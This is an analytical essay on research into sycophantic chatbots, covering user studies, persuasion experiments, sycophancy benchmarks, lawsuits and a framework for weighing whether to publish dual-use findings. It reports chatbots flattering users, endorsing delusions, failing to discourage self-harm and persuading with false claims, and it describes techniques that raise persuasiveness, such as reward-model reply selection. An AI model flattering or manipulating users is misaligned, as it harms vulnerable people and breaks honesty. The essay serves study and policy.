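OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025. Esben Kran, founder of the AI safety research firm Apart Research, told VentureBeat afterwards that because people had noticed the sycophancy, the company might develop it more competently, so that "the exact same thing may be implemented, but instead without the public noticing". Kran, who led work on DarkBench, a test for manipulative behaviour in chatbots, also expected such behaviour to increase as AI companies turned to advertising and shopping to justify their valuations.

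Kran was worried about the future and did not claim that OpenAI had done this. The lesson Kran had in mind would have come from a public backlash, which no journal could have prevented, but a well-designed study can teach it more precisely.

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) comes closest to helping developers build manipulative systems. It separates moving towards the user's opinion from paying compliments, which flattering chatbots usually do together. When the chatbot kept a neutral tone, people found it more authentic and trusted it more if it adapted to their opinion than if it held its own. When it complimented them constantly, adapting made it seem less authentic and lowered trust. A developer could take this as advice to keep the agreement and drop the compliments.

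That advice is more worrying because one-sided facts caused most of the change in attitudes in Rathje's experiments. A company could therefore remove the gushing praise that users complain about and keep the selective evidence that affects their views. The product would seem improved and would score better on a test that counted compliments. Of the four ways to misuse this research, this is the one where published findings seem most likely to help a developer, because users' complaints reveal only the flattery they noticed.

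The farewell experiments only partly support the worry. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people don't notice the hint about one more thing to say, but people rated it as more manipulative than a plain farewell. They didn't hold it against the company, so some tactics may succeed because users tolerate them.

There is some evidence that companies had not done this by early 2026. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy in newer ones. However, they compared only first replies, and subtler sycophancy might appear only later in a conversation.

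### Using trust to change minds

Agreeing with people tends to confirm the views they already hold, so it is little use to a propagandist who wants to change those views. It can even make persuasion harder. Extra sycophancy made Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot less able to draw people away from their initial leanings. A manipulator would have to flatter the person while disputing the opinion, or agree about everything else first and bring up the disputed opinion later.

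The best evidence that an AI could use flattery to manipulate people comes from Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. They asked people 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI, that argued for an assigned answer. Of the advisers' tactics, flattery was most closely associated with successful persuasion. But the flattery wasn't randomly assigned, and advisers may have praised people who were already starting to agree.

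The same experiments also tested whether an adviser can gain people's trust and then abuse it, although the adviser gained that trust by being right rather than agreeable. In the first experiment, an AI gave some people correct advice in four conversations, then argued for a false answer in the fifth. It still persuaded them, though this group had only 24 people. A good record made advisers more persuasive only when people learned the correct answer after each conversation. With that feedback, people followed consistently accurate advisers 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%.

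People also tended to rely heavily on the AI from the start, and relied on it less only after seeing it make mistakes. The fear that a manipulator would carefully cultivate trust therefore seems slightly misplaced, since a manipulator may not need to flatter people first if they trust a chatbot by default.

Two experiments tested more directly whether flattery aids persuasion, and neither found that it did. Frantzi and colleagues studied 616 people in the UK, most of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Compared with people who only recorded their own views, those who talked with a version told to maintain "not far enough" moved 0.96 points in that direction on an 11-point scale. The version told to maintain "too far" moved people 0.38 points the other way. Sycophantic conversations did not change opinions more than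 other conversations, but they left people feeling that the chatbot agreed with them and had argued persuasively, even though it was often maintaining the opposite view.

This is a weak test of whether flattery persuades, because the researchers observed sycophancy rather than assigning it, and only about one conversation in eleven lacked it. The analysis may also have hidden an effect. If flattery made both versions more persuasive, it would have moved opinions down the scale in one group and up in the other, and these shifts would partly cancel in a single average across the groups.

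In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 participants whether an imaginary city should set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier, as experts recommended. Each participant then chatted with a randomly assigned version of an AI assistant that argued against the experts. Every version used the same arguments, but some added greetings, emojis and praise such as "Great question", some explained the points through the user's job or hobbies, and some did both. The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding only warmth or only personal references made it less persuasive, while adding both made it about as persuasive as the plain version. In every group, most people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat.

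Praising a question is mild flattery, and a chatbot that seemed to admire the user's judgment might have been more persuasive. But the result counts against the idea that all flattery makes an argument easier to accept. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* is consistent with this, since attitudes in that study stayed largely stable even where trust changed.

Evidence from online arguments supports the fear more, but is harder to interpret. Dönmez and Falenska had three older models reply to posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds and mark the replies that succeed. Nearly all the AI replies expressed trust in the poster, often with a phrase like "I understand your perspective". Paid readers compared 100 replies from GPT-3.5 with human replies that had changed the poster's mind, and in 83 cases judged the AI's more likely to do so. But these readers were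 guessing what would persuade someone else. The human replies that had worked seldom expressed this kind of trust, though they offered knowledge or pointed out common ground more often than unsuccessful replies did.

*Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) finds that people were more likely to change their minds when the two sides expressed similar values over the whole exchange. Similarity at the start made no detectable difference. A skilled persuader may have adapted to the other person's values, or the other person may have started to sound like the persuader because the argument was working.

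He and colleagues compared persuaders that adapted to the listener's existing preferences with ones that reasoned about what the listener stood to gain or lose. In the larger of their tests, which had 1,000 scenarios, when persuaders had full information about the listener's payoffs, the adaptive approach succeeded in 21% of cases and the best of the reasoning approaches in 98%. The listeners were AI models, so the test is weak evidence about people.

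There is good evidence that chatbots can change people's minds, but little evidence that flattery helps. The studies linking flattery to persuasion are correlational, and the one that randomly added praise to otherwise identical arguments found that the praise backfired. None of these studies tested the most worrying case, in which a chatbot agrees with someone for weeks and then asks for money or a vote. Ibrahim's three-week experiment left users feeling increasingly understood, but it did not test what the chatbot could then persuade them to do.

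### Whether anyone has done this

None of these researchers, including those who warn about misuse, reports a case of a developer using published sycophancy research to manipulate users. De Freitas and colleagues found manipulation in commercial products, but it predated their paper. They leave open whether it came from the developers' instructions or from training, and whether the designers knew about it.

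The lack of a known case of a developer using this research to build a manipulative system is only mildly reassuring, because such a case would be hard to recognise. A chatbot deliberately designed to flatter people using published findings would behave much like one that learned to flatter them from training on users' ratings, and a company has no reason to disclose which method it used. Proof would probably have to come from internal documents, through a lawsuit or a whistleblower.

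## The case that identifying the effects protects users

Training on users' approval can make a chatbot sycophantic without anyone intending it. Supporters of influence studies argue that such training also perpetuates the problem, because users reward the behaviour that harms them. If they are right, neither user ratings nor competition between companies will reduce sycophancy, and evidence against it has to come from a source other than ratings or the market.

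### Why users' choices may not fix the problem

People usually stop using a product that lets them down, which gives its maker a reason to improve it. Cheng and colleagues argue that sycophancy removes this incentive. In their experiments, people trusted the sycophantic chatbot and were keener to use it again, even though it left them less willing to apologise. A company that trains its model on immediate satisfaction will therefore tend to make it more agreeable, and one that makes its model more critical may lose users to a rival. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce the harm, and call for regulators to treat sycophancy as a distinct and so far unregulated category of harm.

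Sycophantic AI also harms some people who never use it. If a user decides not to apologise to their sister after a chatbot takes their side, the sister can't rate the chatbot's response.

The GPT-4o update of 2025 is the best real example of this incentive. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, expert testers had told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt slightly off", but the company released the update because users who tried it had responded well.

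OpenAI later withdrew the update, so companies do respond to flattery that people notice and dislike. The incentive argument is therefore strongest for sycophancy that users already accept, because a company gains little by reducing it.

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who had no part in the study, wrote a commentary for the same issue of *Science*. *In defense of social friction* (2026) argues that sycophantic AI distorts people's social judgments and behaviour. She told *Scientific American* that the flattery is subtle and that "it makes us feel good".

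Friction of this kind is unpleasant but often useful, since a friend who takes the other side may lead someone to apologise. Consistent with this, an exploratory analysis by Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a quarrel or consider that person's point of view. Myra Cheng, the lead author, told Stanford that she worries more broadly that people "will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations". The evidence for that is thin so far, and Ibrahim's three-week experiment found no sign that people withdrew from others.

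### Showing people a harm they can't see

Someone who gets flattering advice doesn't see what a blunter adviser would have written, or how they would have acted after reading it. Researchers can compare the effects of flattering and blunter advice across a group by giving similar people different advisers.

People's own impressions are a poor substitute for this research, because they are almost no help in judging whether advice is neutral. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues add that people mentioned objectivity about equally often whether or not the chatbot had flattered them.

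The preprint also suggests that users' preferences may change once they can see the sycophancy, just as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. This is a hopeful guess, and early results on warning labels are discouraging. If knowing about flattery doesn't protect users, publishing the research would have to protect them mainly by informing the people who build and oversee chatbots.

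The experiments by Cheng and colleagues can at least rule out remedies that sound sensible, such as a cooler tone or a notice that the adviser is an AI. The researchers describe their experiments as a "blueprint" for testing other remedies. A researcher could keep the same quarrel, live chat and questions, then add a warning or change the model's training and see whether people become more willing to apologise. To show how much of the harm a remedy removes, the test would also need a neutral condition, which Cheng's experiments lacked.

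### Measures to run before release

A developer can't run a three-week experiment on every new version of a model, but it can run an automated test. *ELEPHANT* builds its test on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image that people want others to accept. The 2026 version measures four ways in which a model can protect it. For three of them, a second model marks each answer 1 if the behaviour is present and 0 if it is absent, and the score is:

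score = average over all prompts of (model's mark − human adviser's mark)

A score of zero means the model shows the behaviour as often as people do. On ordinary requests for advice, the 11 tested models scored well above zero on all three behaviours.

| Behaviour | What it means | Models | Human advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Tells users that their feelings or views are valid | 72% | 22% |
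| Indirectness | Hedges instead of giving clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Framing | Accepts the user's assumptions without question | 88% | 60% |

Three people labelled 450 examples to check GPT-4o's automatic marking. Its marks matched their majority label at least 83% of the time on each measure.

These scores are an imperfect measure of sycophancy. Validation is sometimes what a person needs, and a model that disagrees with human advisers may have different moral standards rather than a habit of flattery. The fourth measure, moral sycophancy, addresses the second problem. The researchers took 1,591 disputes in which Reddit voters had cleared the person posting, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other side's perspective. They then asked each model to judge both versions, allowing only a verdict of "at fault" or "not at fault". A model with any consistent moral view should clear one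 side and blame the other. On average, the models cleared both sides in 48% of disputes, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

No single user could discover this, because each presents only one side. But the 48% probably includes some leniency as well as flattery. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* gives an example pair in which a 15-year-old is angry that a parent went out for drinks without making dinner, and the parent wanted a night out with coworkers. A reasonable person might blame neither, but the test cannot record that answer.

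ELEPHANT uses single questions, whereas many of the cases that alarm the public involved conversations that went on for weeks. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 589 real conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. After each user message, the researchers give the tested model the conversation so far and ask it for the next reply. They then discard that reply and continue with the original transcript, so that every model faces the same conversation. Another model rates each reply from 0 to 10 for one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, professing romantic feelings or discouraging self-harm, and a cut-off turns the rating into a yes or no.

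Longer conversations made some of the results worse. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% once the researchers added 350 earlier messages. A developer that tested only short exchanges would miss this increase.

The results also show that a low sycophancy score is not enough to protect users. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had the lowest sycophancy rate of any model tested, at 9.9%. But in conversations where a user talked about self-harm or violence, it discouraged harm only 5.0% of the time. GPT-5.4 was about twice as sycophantic and discouraged harm 63.2% of the time. A company that trained only to reduce sycophancy could release a model that does very little for a user in danger.

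DelusionEval is still a rough measure. Eighteen people can't represent everyone who comes to harm, and the automatic judge matched human labels only 77.9% of the time. Moore and colleagues warn developers not to treat a good score as proof that a model is clinically safe.

At least one major developer, Anthropic, now reports on this kind of behaviour in its system cards, the documents it releases with a new model to describe how it tested the model and what it found. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes evaluations of user wellbeing and honesty. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, which suggests that it also watches for the opposite fault.

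This counts against the strongest version of the incentive argument, which implies that companies have no reason to reduce sycophancy. It may instead show that outside research works by making a flattering model embarrassing to release. Both explanations fit the public evidence.

Buyers also can't tell from Claude's improvement on an earlier model how it compares with its rivals, and the answer can depend on the test. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* points out that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on one benchmark, SycEval, and the least sycophantic on another, ELEPHANT. A company that picks its own test can pick one that favors its model. Published tests make this harder because anyone can run the ones the company left out.

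### Something to hold companies to

In August 2025, three former federal consumer protection officials published a list of questions for AI companies. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) asks, among other things:

- whether the company has run A/B tests of sycophantic behaviour to see how it affects engagement, retention or paid subscriptions, and what it found
- whether the executives responsible for sycophancy earn more when users send more messages
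- how the company keeps measures of accuracy separate from measures of user satisfaction
- whether longer chat histories lead to more extreme or unsafe answers

The same page lists the published tests it draws on, including the 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues and an early version of ELEPHANT. Such research helps investigators ask for a specific number instead of a general assurance. It can also supply an answer when companies don't. A year after Georgetown asked about chat histories, DelusionEval partly answered the question without any company's internal records.

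In December 2025, state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Apple, Replika and other companies, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* reported. Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs* counts 42 signatories and says they threatened civil and criminal prosecution if companies did not adopt adequate safeguards. According to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), they called sycophantic outputs "dark patterns", a term for designs that trick or pressure users, and warned that existing state laws might already apply.

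Fox Rothschild's summary of the letter defines sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, the same wording Georgetown uses. The shared phrase suggests that officials and policy researchers drew on the same material, but not that any particular experiment prompted the letter.

The research is less directly linked to lawsuits. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to keep users engaged through sycophantic conversations, and that its design decisions led to Alice Carrier's suicide. In the organization's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Allan Brooks alleges that OpenAI made ChatGPT "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" while knowing that some users would suffer depression and psychosis. A San Francisco court brought several similar cases together in February 2026, according to Tech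 Justice Law Project.

Plaintiffs in such cases generally have to show that the company could have foreseen the harm and that its product caused it. Recent experiments help only a little with either. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, more than a year before Cheng's preprint, so older work such as Sharma's is better evidence of what the company should have known at the time. On causation, Cheng's experiments show that a chatbot can change how people judge a minor quarrel, a much less serious effect than psychosis or suicide. DelusionEval is more relevant, but it measures what models write, not how their replies affect people. Both sides could also question its independence, because OpenAI and Google helped fund it and Brooks helped connect the research team with the people whose chats it uses.

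Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI shows a more promising use of outside research. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) argues that OpenAI misled consumers by marketing ChatGPT as reliable, and cites an international study in which about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events contained errors. That study measured accuracy, but a published sycophancy score could support the same kind of claim if a company advertised its chatbot as an impartial adviser, and the state would not have to prove that the chatbot had caused anyone's illness.

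Journalists already use such scores. *ChatGPT told them they were special*, an article about the lawsuits, reports that GPT-4o ranked highest among OpenAI's models for both sycophancy and delusion on Spiral-Bench, a public test that uses simulated conversations. It also reports that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 scored much lower. A public score can therefore support both a complaint against a company and the company's claim to have improved.

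### Whether the alarm has already been raised

A critic could accept all this and still doubt the need for more studies. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update for being too flattering, the attorneys general had sent their letter and, as Moore and colleagues note, Congress had held five hearings that year on chatbots and mental health. Georgetown Law wrote that leading AI firms do not deny that sycophancy can cause serious harm. Cheng's paper appeared in *Science* only in March 2026. If everyone already agrees that there is a problem, each new experiment adds little to the warning but may still help someone design a manipulative system.

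This objection is right about some studies. Regulators would learn almost nothing new from another one-session experiment that compares an approving chatbot with a condemning one. But people can agree that sycophancy is bad without knowing how bad it is, which products are worst or what to change, and later studies have changed the answers to all three questions.

Some of the corrections were reassuring. Ibrahim's team found smaller effects when the comparison was a neutral chatbot, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot drew people away from their first leanings. A regulator who had acted only on the early alarming results might have restricted a product that was improving people's decisions.

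Most researchers test models through the connection that software developers use, because it is quick and easy to control, but the public mostly uses apps and websites. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* compared the two by running ELEPHANT's questions through both and collecting 57,000 answers. It found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were more sycophantic in their consumer versions than developer-connection tests suggested. Across the four measures together, ChatGPT gave sycophantic answers 82% of the time in its consumer version and 64% through the developer connection. The figures were 64% and 45% for Claude, and 57% and 47% for Gemini. DeepSeek was less sycophantic in its consumer version, at 61% compared with 68%, mainly because that version was much less likely to clear both sides of a dispute.

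Some of the extra sycophancy may be harmless warmth, since the totals include validation and indirectness. The study also can't isolate which feature of the consumer versions caused the difference. But it shows that a regulator who relied on tests of the developer connection would often underestimate the sycophancy the public encounters, so an audit before release should cover the finished product. The team published the software it used to collect answers from the consumer versions, so other outsiders can repeat the check.

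These measurements need repeating because the products keep changing, sometimes for the worse. In DelusionEval, the rate of delusional replies rose from 32% for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for GPT-4o, then fell to 16% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 encouraged a personal bond with the user about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Users can't learn from a 2025 warning which of these models to worry about. The case for continuing the research is therefore strongest for studies that measure current products or test remedies, and a manipulator need not learn much from these about which kinds of flattery work best.

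## The case for judging each release separately

A team studying how sycophantic AI influences users can release some of its materials without the others. Cheng's team, for example, published its chatbots' instructions but held back the live conversations. Other teams might have an average score, a set of conversations or a trained model to release. Some of these materials add almost nothing to what someone building a manipulative chatbot could already do, while others might save that person months of work. Researchers should therefore decide separately whether to publish each one, though arguments for and against influence studies both tend to treat a study as a single thing to publish or withhold.

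Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out the fullest version of this view in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, before most sycophancy research was published. They asked when publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than it helps people trying to stop them. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, an early language model. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. By contrast, a University of Washington team that had designed a model called Grover to write disinformation argued that defenders needed to study the threat. The team published Grover's code and at first shared the largest version only with researchers who asked by email, but released it to everyone some months later.

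### What misusers and defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe's first question about misusers is whether they would have the knowledge anyway. Misusers might discover it themselves, as a company can by running tests on its own users, or learn it from each other, as when one fraudster passes a ready-made script to another.

Misusers also have to be able to apply what they learn. That depends on whether they read and understand the research, how much else they would need, and how easily they can turn defensive knowledge to harmful ends. A sycophancy score is easy to misuse, because a developer only has to reverse its sign to reward sycophancy instead of penalising it. The finding that approval makes people less willing to apologise is much harder to exploit, since a misuser would still need a chatbot, users and a way to profit from them.

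Publication helps people of middling ability most, because they can use the research but could not have produced it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone", and it shifts with what researchers release. A new insight helps strong teams that had narrowly missed it. Code helps weaker teams, since a strong team could rebuild it from the paper. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, help people who can't afford to train a model themselves. For sycophancy research, the zone probably includes small firms that build companion apps on other companies' models and have programmers but no researchers.

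The same two questions apply to defenders. A study may give them an idea for a remedy or simply alert them to a problem, and an alert is worth little if they already know. Shevlane and Dafoe then add three factors that matter only for defence:

- **Resources:** how many more people would work on a remedy after reading the study.
- **Available solutions:** whether an effective remedy is possible at all.
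- **Cost of spreading them:** whether one company can make the change centrally, or millions of people have to change their habits.

A remedy can do well on one of these and badly on another. A warning banner takes almost no work to add to every chatbot, but in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, an experiment with 2,610 people, the banners did not reliably weaken the flattery's effect.

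Researchers often defend a risky paper by saying that another team will soon publish the same thing, or that the paper adds only a small step to existing work. Shevlane and Dafoe reject both defences. If every team reasons this way, every team publishes, and nobody considers whether the field should. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask which decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field".

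This is a good rule for new work but too strict for exact repeats. The warning-label study printed chatbot instructions based on those that Cheng's team had already made public, so leaving them out would have hidden nothing. A better defence for printing them, which doesn't depend on what other researchers do, is that anyone who wants a flattering chatbot can write similar instructions in a few minutes, so even a ban across the whole field would hardly slow them down.

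### Why software security is a poor guide

Much of the argument about GPT-2 used terms from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first and the public later. OpenAI described its gradual release of the model as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a security term. Its critics also used security arguments, saying that attackers will find the flaw anyway, defenders need the details, and secrecy offers little protection.

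Shevlane and Dafoe think these arguments often work for software because software is unusually easy to fix. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Software flaws are also easier to find than scientific discoveries, so attackers are more likely to find them without help.

Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix than flaws in software. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. There was no simple, fully effective fix short of replacing each building's whole lock system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often more like the lock problem than a software flaw, because it exploits social habits. For example, criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice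 on the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice.

Sycophancy partly resembles both. Nobody can patch people's liking for agreement, and a fraudster who runs a flattering model won't install anyone else's fix. But if a company has made its chatbot sycophantic by accident, the defect is in the product and the company can correct it for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its GPT-4o update. In an appendix on unintended harms, Shevlane and Dafoe likewise write that a key solution in such cases is to fix the technology itself.

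The same finding can therefore help defenders more when sycophancy is accidental and help misusers more when it is deliberate. Researchers have to judge which problem is larger. So far there is at least one well-known case of accidental sycophancy in a major product, and no known case of someone using published sycophancy research to manipulate people. This is a reason to publish most findings.

Detecting misuse doesn't always solve the problem either. When Grover's developers used their own detector to filter out the articles it could recognise, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector was retrained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to make a detector freely available. Public sycophancy tests have a similar weakness, since developers can train against them.

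They tentatively conclude that, in "a significant fraction of cases," publishing AI research will do more to help misuse than to prevent it. They deliberately leave out the general benefits of open science, which may still justify publishing in some of those cases.

### The balance as an inequality

Shevlane and Dafoe don't give a formula, but their factors fit into a rough one. Releasing an artefact reduces harm overall if:

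*H* × *n*₁ × *a*₁ < *G* × *n*₂ × *a*₂ × *r* × *s* × *c*

The left side is the harm the release adds. *H* is the harm misusers could do with the artefact, *n*₁ is the chance that they would not otherwise have it, and *a*₁ is the chance that they can apply it. The right side is the harm the release prevents. *G* is the harm defenders could prevent with a perfect remedy, and *n*₂ and *a*₂ are the same two chances for defenders. *r* is the chance that someone has the resources to develop a remedy, *s* is the share of the harm the remedy stops, and *c* is the share of users it reaches, which will be low if the remedy is expensive to spread. Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent, which is only roughly true.

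Suppose a team has trained a model to predict which replies will make users trust a chatbot most, and is deciding whether to release it. The numbers below are invented.

| | Misusers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Harm at stake (*H*, *G*) | 100 | 100 |
| Chance they would not have the model otherwise (*n*₁, *n*₂) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance they can apply it (*a*₁, *a*₂) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance someone has the resources for a remedy (*r*) | – | 0.5 |
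| Share of the harm the remedy stops (*s*) | – | 0.5 |
| Share of users the remedy reaches (*c*) | – | 0.8 |
| **Result** | **40 added** | **8 prevented** |

On these numbers, the team should withhold the model. Even if someone were certain to develop a remedy that worked perfectly and reached every user, the release would prevent only as much harm as it adds, 40 units.

The answer could reverse if misusers can already easily get an equivalent model. In that case, *n*₁ might be 0.05 instead of 0.8, and the release would add only 2.5 units of harm while still preventing 8. The answer changes when *n*₁ falls below 0.16. Making manipulation twice as harmful would double both the harm added and the harm prevented without changing the answer, so the team would learn more from finding out what misusers already have than from debating how bad manipulation is.

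### Where added influence comes from

The example assumes that a trained model would make misusers considerably more effective. The largest body of evidence on this is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, usually talked to a model that tried to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The study compared people who had a persuasive conversation with people who did not. The results show which kinds of artefact add influence, but they don't measure sycophancy, because the models' task was to persuade people rather than flatter them.

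The instruction researchers gave a model substantially affected how persuasive it was. When they told it to be as persuasive as it could, it moved opinions by 8.34 points on average. When they told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, it moved them by 10.60 points, or 27% more. Some strategies from research on persuasion did worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values.

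Post-training, which adapts a model after its initial training on text, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The effective method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one that the reward model scored highest. In openly available models, this added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3, an increase of about a third. It raised one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no detectable difference.

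Commercial models gained much less from the reward model, only 0.63 points on an average of 9.8. The advice to use plenty of facts would therefore probably help someone using a leading commercial chatbot more than the reward model would. The reward model matters most to someone running a small model on their own computer, where no company's safeguards apply.

OpenAI's own training also made a large difference to persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. The researchers estimate that training a model with 100 times as much computing power would add only 3.2 points. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed, but the change added far more persuasiveness than the researchers' reward model added to commercial models.

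The more persuasive models were also less accurate. When told to use facts, the March 2025 GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about two points. Telling a model to make things up produced more falsehoods but no more persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues think the errors are more likely a by-product of the extra persuasiveness than its cause. When the team combined the most persuasive settings, the models moved opinions by 15.9 points, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate. This loss of accuracy may deter a company that sells reliable answers, but a propagandist has little reason to care about it.

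A later study shows how easily someone can reuse a published finding. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave newer models the fact-heavy strategy from the earlier experiments and compared them with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters see the AI's instructions, practise against it and read what it would have said in their place. Those 43 used more facts afterwards but were not detectably more persuasive. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, its lead over these coached debaters disappeared.

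This is a clear case of Shevlane and Dafoe's point about the ability to apply knowledge. The same strategy helped a system that can write almost 300 words in under a second far more than it helped people who needed a minute and a half to write 50. The study also suggests that ordinary users can't do much to defend themselves, because their sense of whether the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. But when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

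A finding is therefore not always safer to release than a trained model. The advice "use plenty of facts" fits in one sentence, but many would-be propagandists would not have known to follow it, because researchers had disagreed about whether facts persuade people on political questions. A misuser would learn almost nothing new from instructions for a flattering chatbot, even though they are longer.

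### When harmless training data has harmful effects

A dataset may not be safe to release even if a check finds no harmful material in it. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI and elsewhere, shows why. The researchers started with arguments that Durmus and colleagues had released in 2024 for research on persuasion, and removed all the deceptive ones. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the remaining 1,000 or so arguments, which were on uncontroversial topics.

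The researchers then tested the model on several kinds of claims. A simulated user disagreed with each claim, and the model had no instructions to persuade anyone. They counted how often it tried to persuade the user in its first reply.

| Type of claim | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Undermining human control | 25% | 33% |
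| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |
| Controversial topics | 78% | 77% |

In one case, the user said that kidnapping and torturing someone was wrong. The original model agreed, but the trained model replied that such measures might be necessary in some situations.

The experiment used one small model and measured attempts at persuasion, not whether they would succeed with real people. But no run took more than four hours on a single graphics processor, so a developer who wanted a better sales assistant could do something similar and get the same side effect without noticing. Chang and colleagues also tried steering the model's internal activations towards sycophancy, which did not reliably make it more likely to attempt persuasion. This fits the earlier evidence that flattery and persuasion are fairly separate, and suggests that a sycophancy vector would be of little use to a propagandist.

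Training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations from a public collection and told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing the facts. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations and tested them on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on average, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a sad user says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

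To check whether warmth, rather than the extra training, caused the problem, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same conversations. These models did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing models to be warm, without training them, could also cause errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent. So in this case, a trained model would be more useful to a misuser than a set of instructions.

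Withholding the trained models might still not achieve much, because a competent developer could repeat the work from the preprint. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* includes the rewriting instructions and the training settings, and the researchers trained their open models on a server with two or three high-end graphics processors. The preprint also warns that "bad actors" could use such models to exploit vulnerable people. The published version's discussion omits that sentence but keeps the more general warning that testing a model before release can miss risks created when other developers customise it.

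### Grading what a sycophancy experiment releases

The table below lists what a sycophancy experiment might release, graded by how much each item would add to what a misuser can already do. Most experiments produce only the first few items.

| Artefact | Who would gain most | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires and analysis code | Researchers checking the results | Very low |
| The chatbot's instructions | Researchers repeating the experiment | Very low |
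| Expected findings, such as that approval makes people surer they are right | Regulators and developers | Low |
| Surprising findings, such as which kinds of flattery users fail to notice | Defenders and misusers alike | Moderate |
| Test questions and a scoring method | Developers, whether they want less flattery or more | Moderate |
| Tens of thousands of conversations with users' ratings | Anyone who wants to train a model on them | High |
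| A model trained to flatter | Small operators who can't train their own | Moderate to high |
| A reward model trained on users' reactions | Small operators with an open model | High |

**Instructions.** Withholding the chatbot's instructions would protect hardly anyone. The chatbot in a typical experiment is an ordinary commercial model with a short set of instructions. In the warning-label study, it had to side with the user and could not suggest any action unless the user asked. Much of the rest of its instructions covered routine matters, such as ending the conversation after eight messages and never asking for identifying details.

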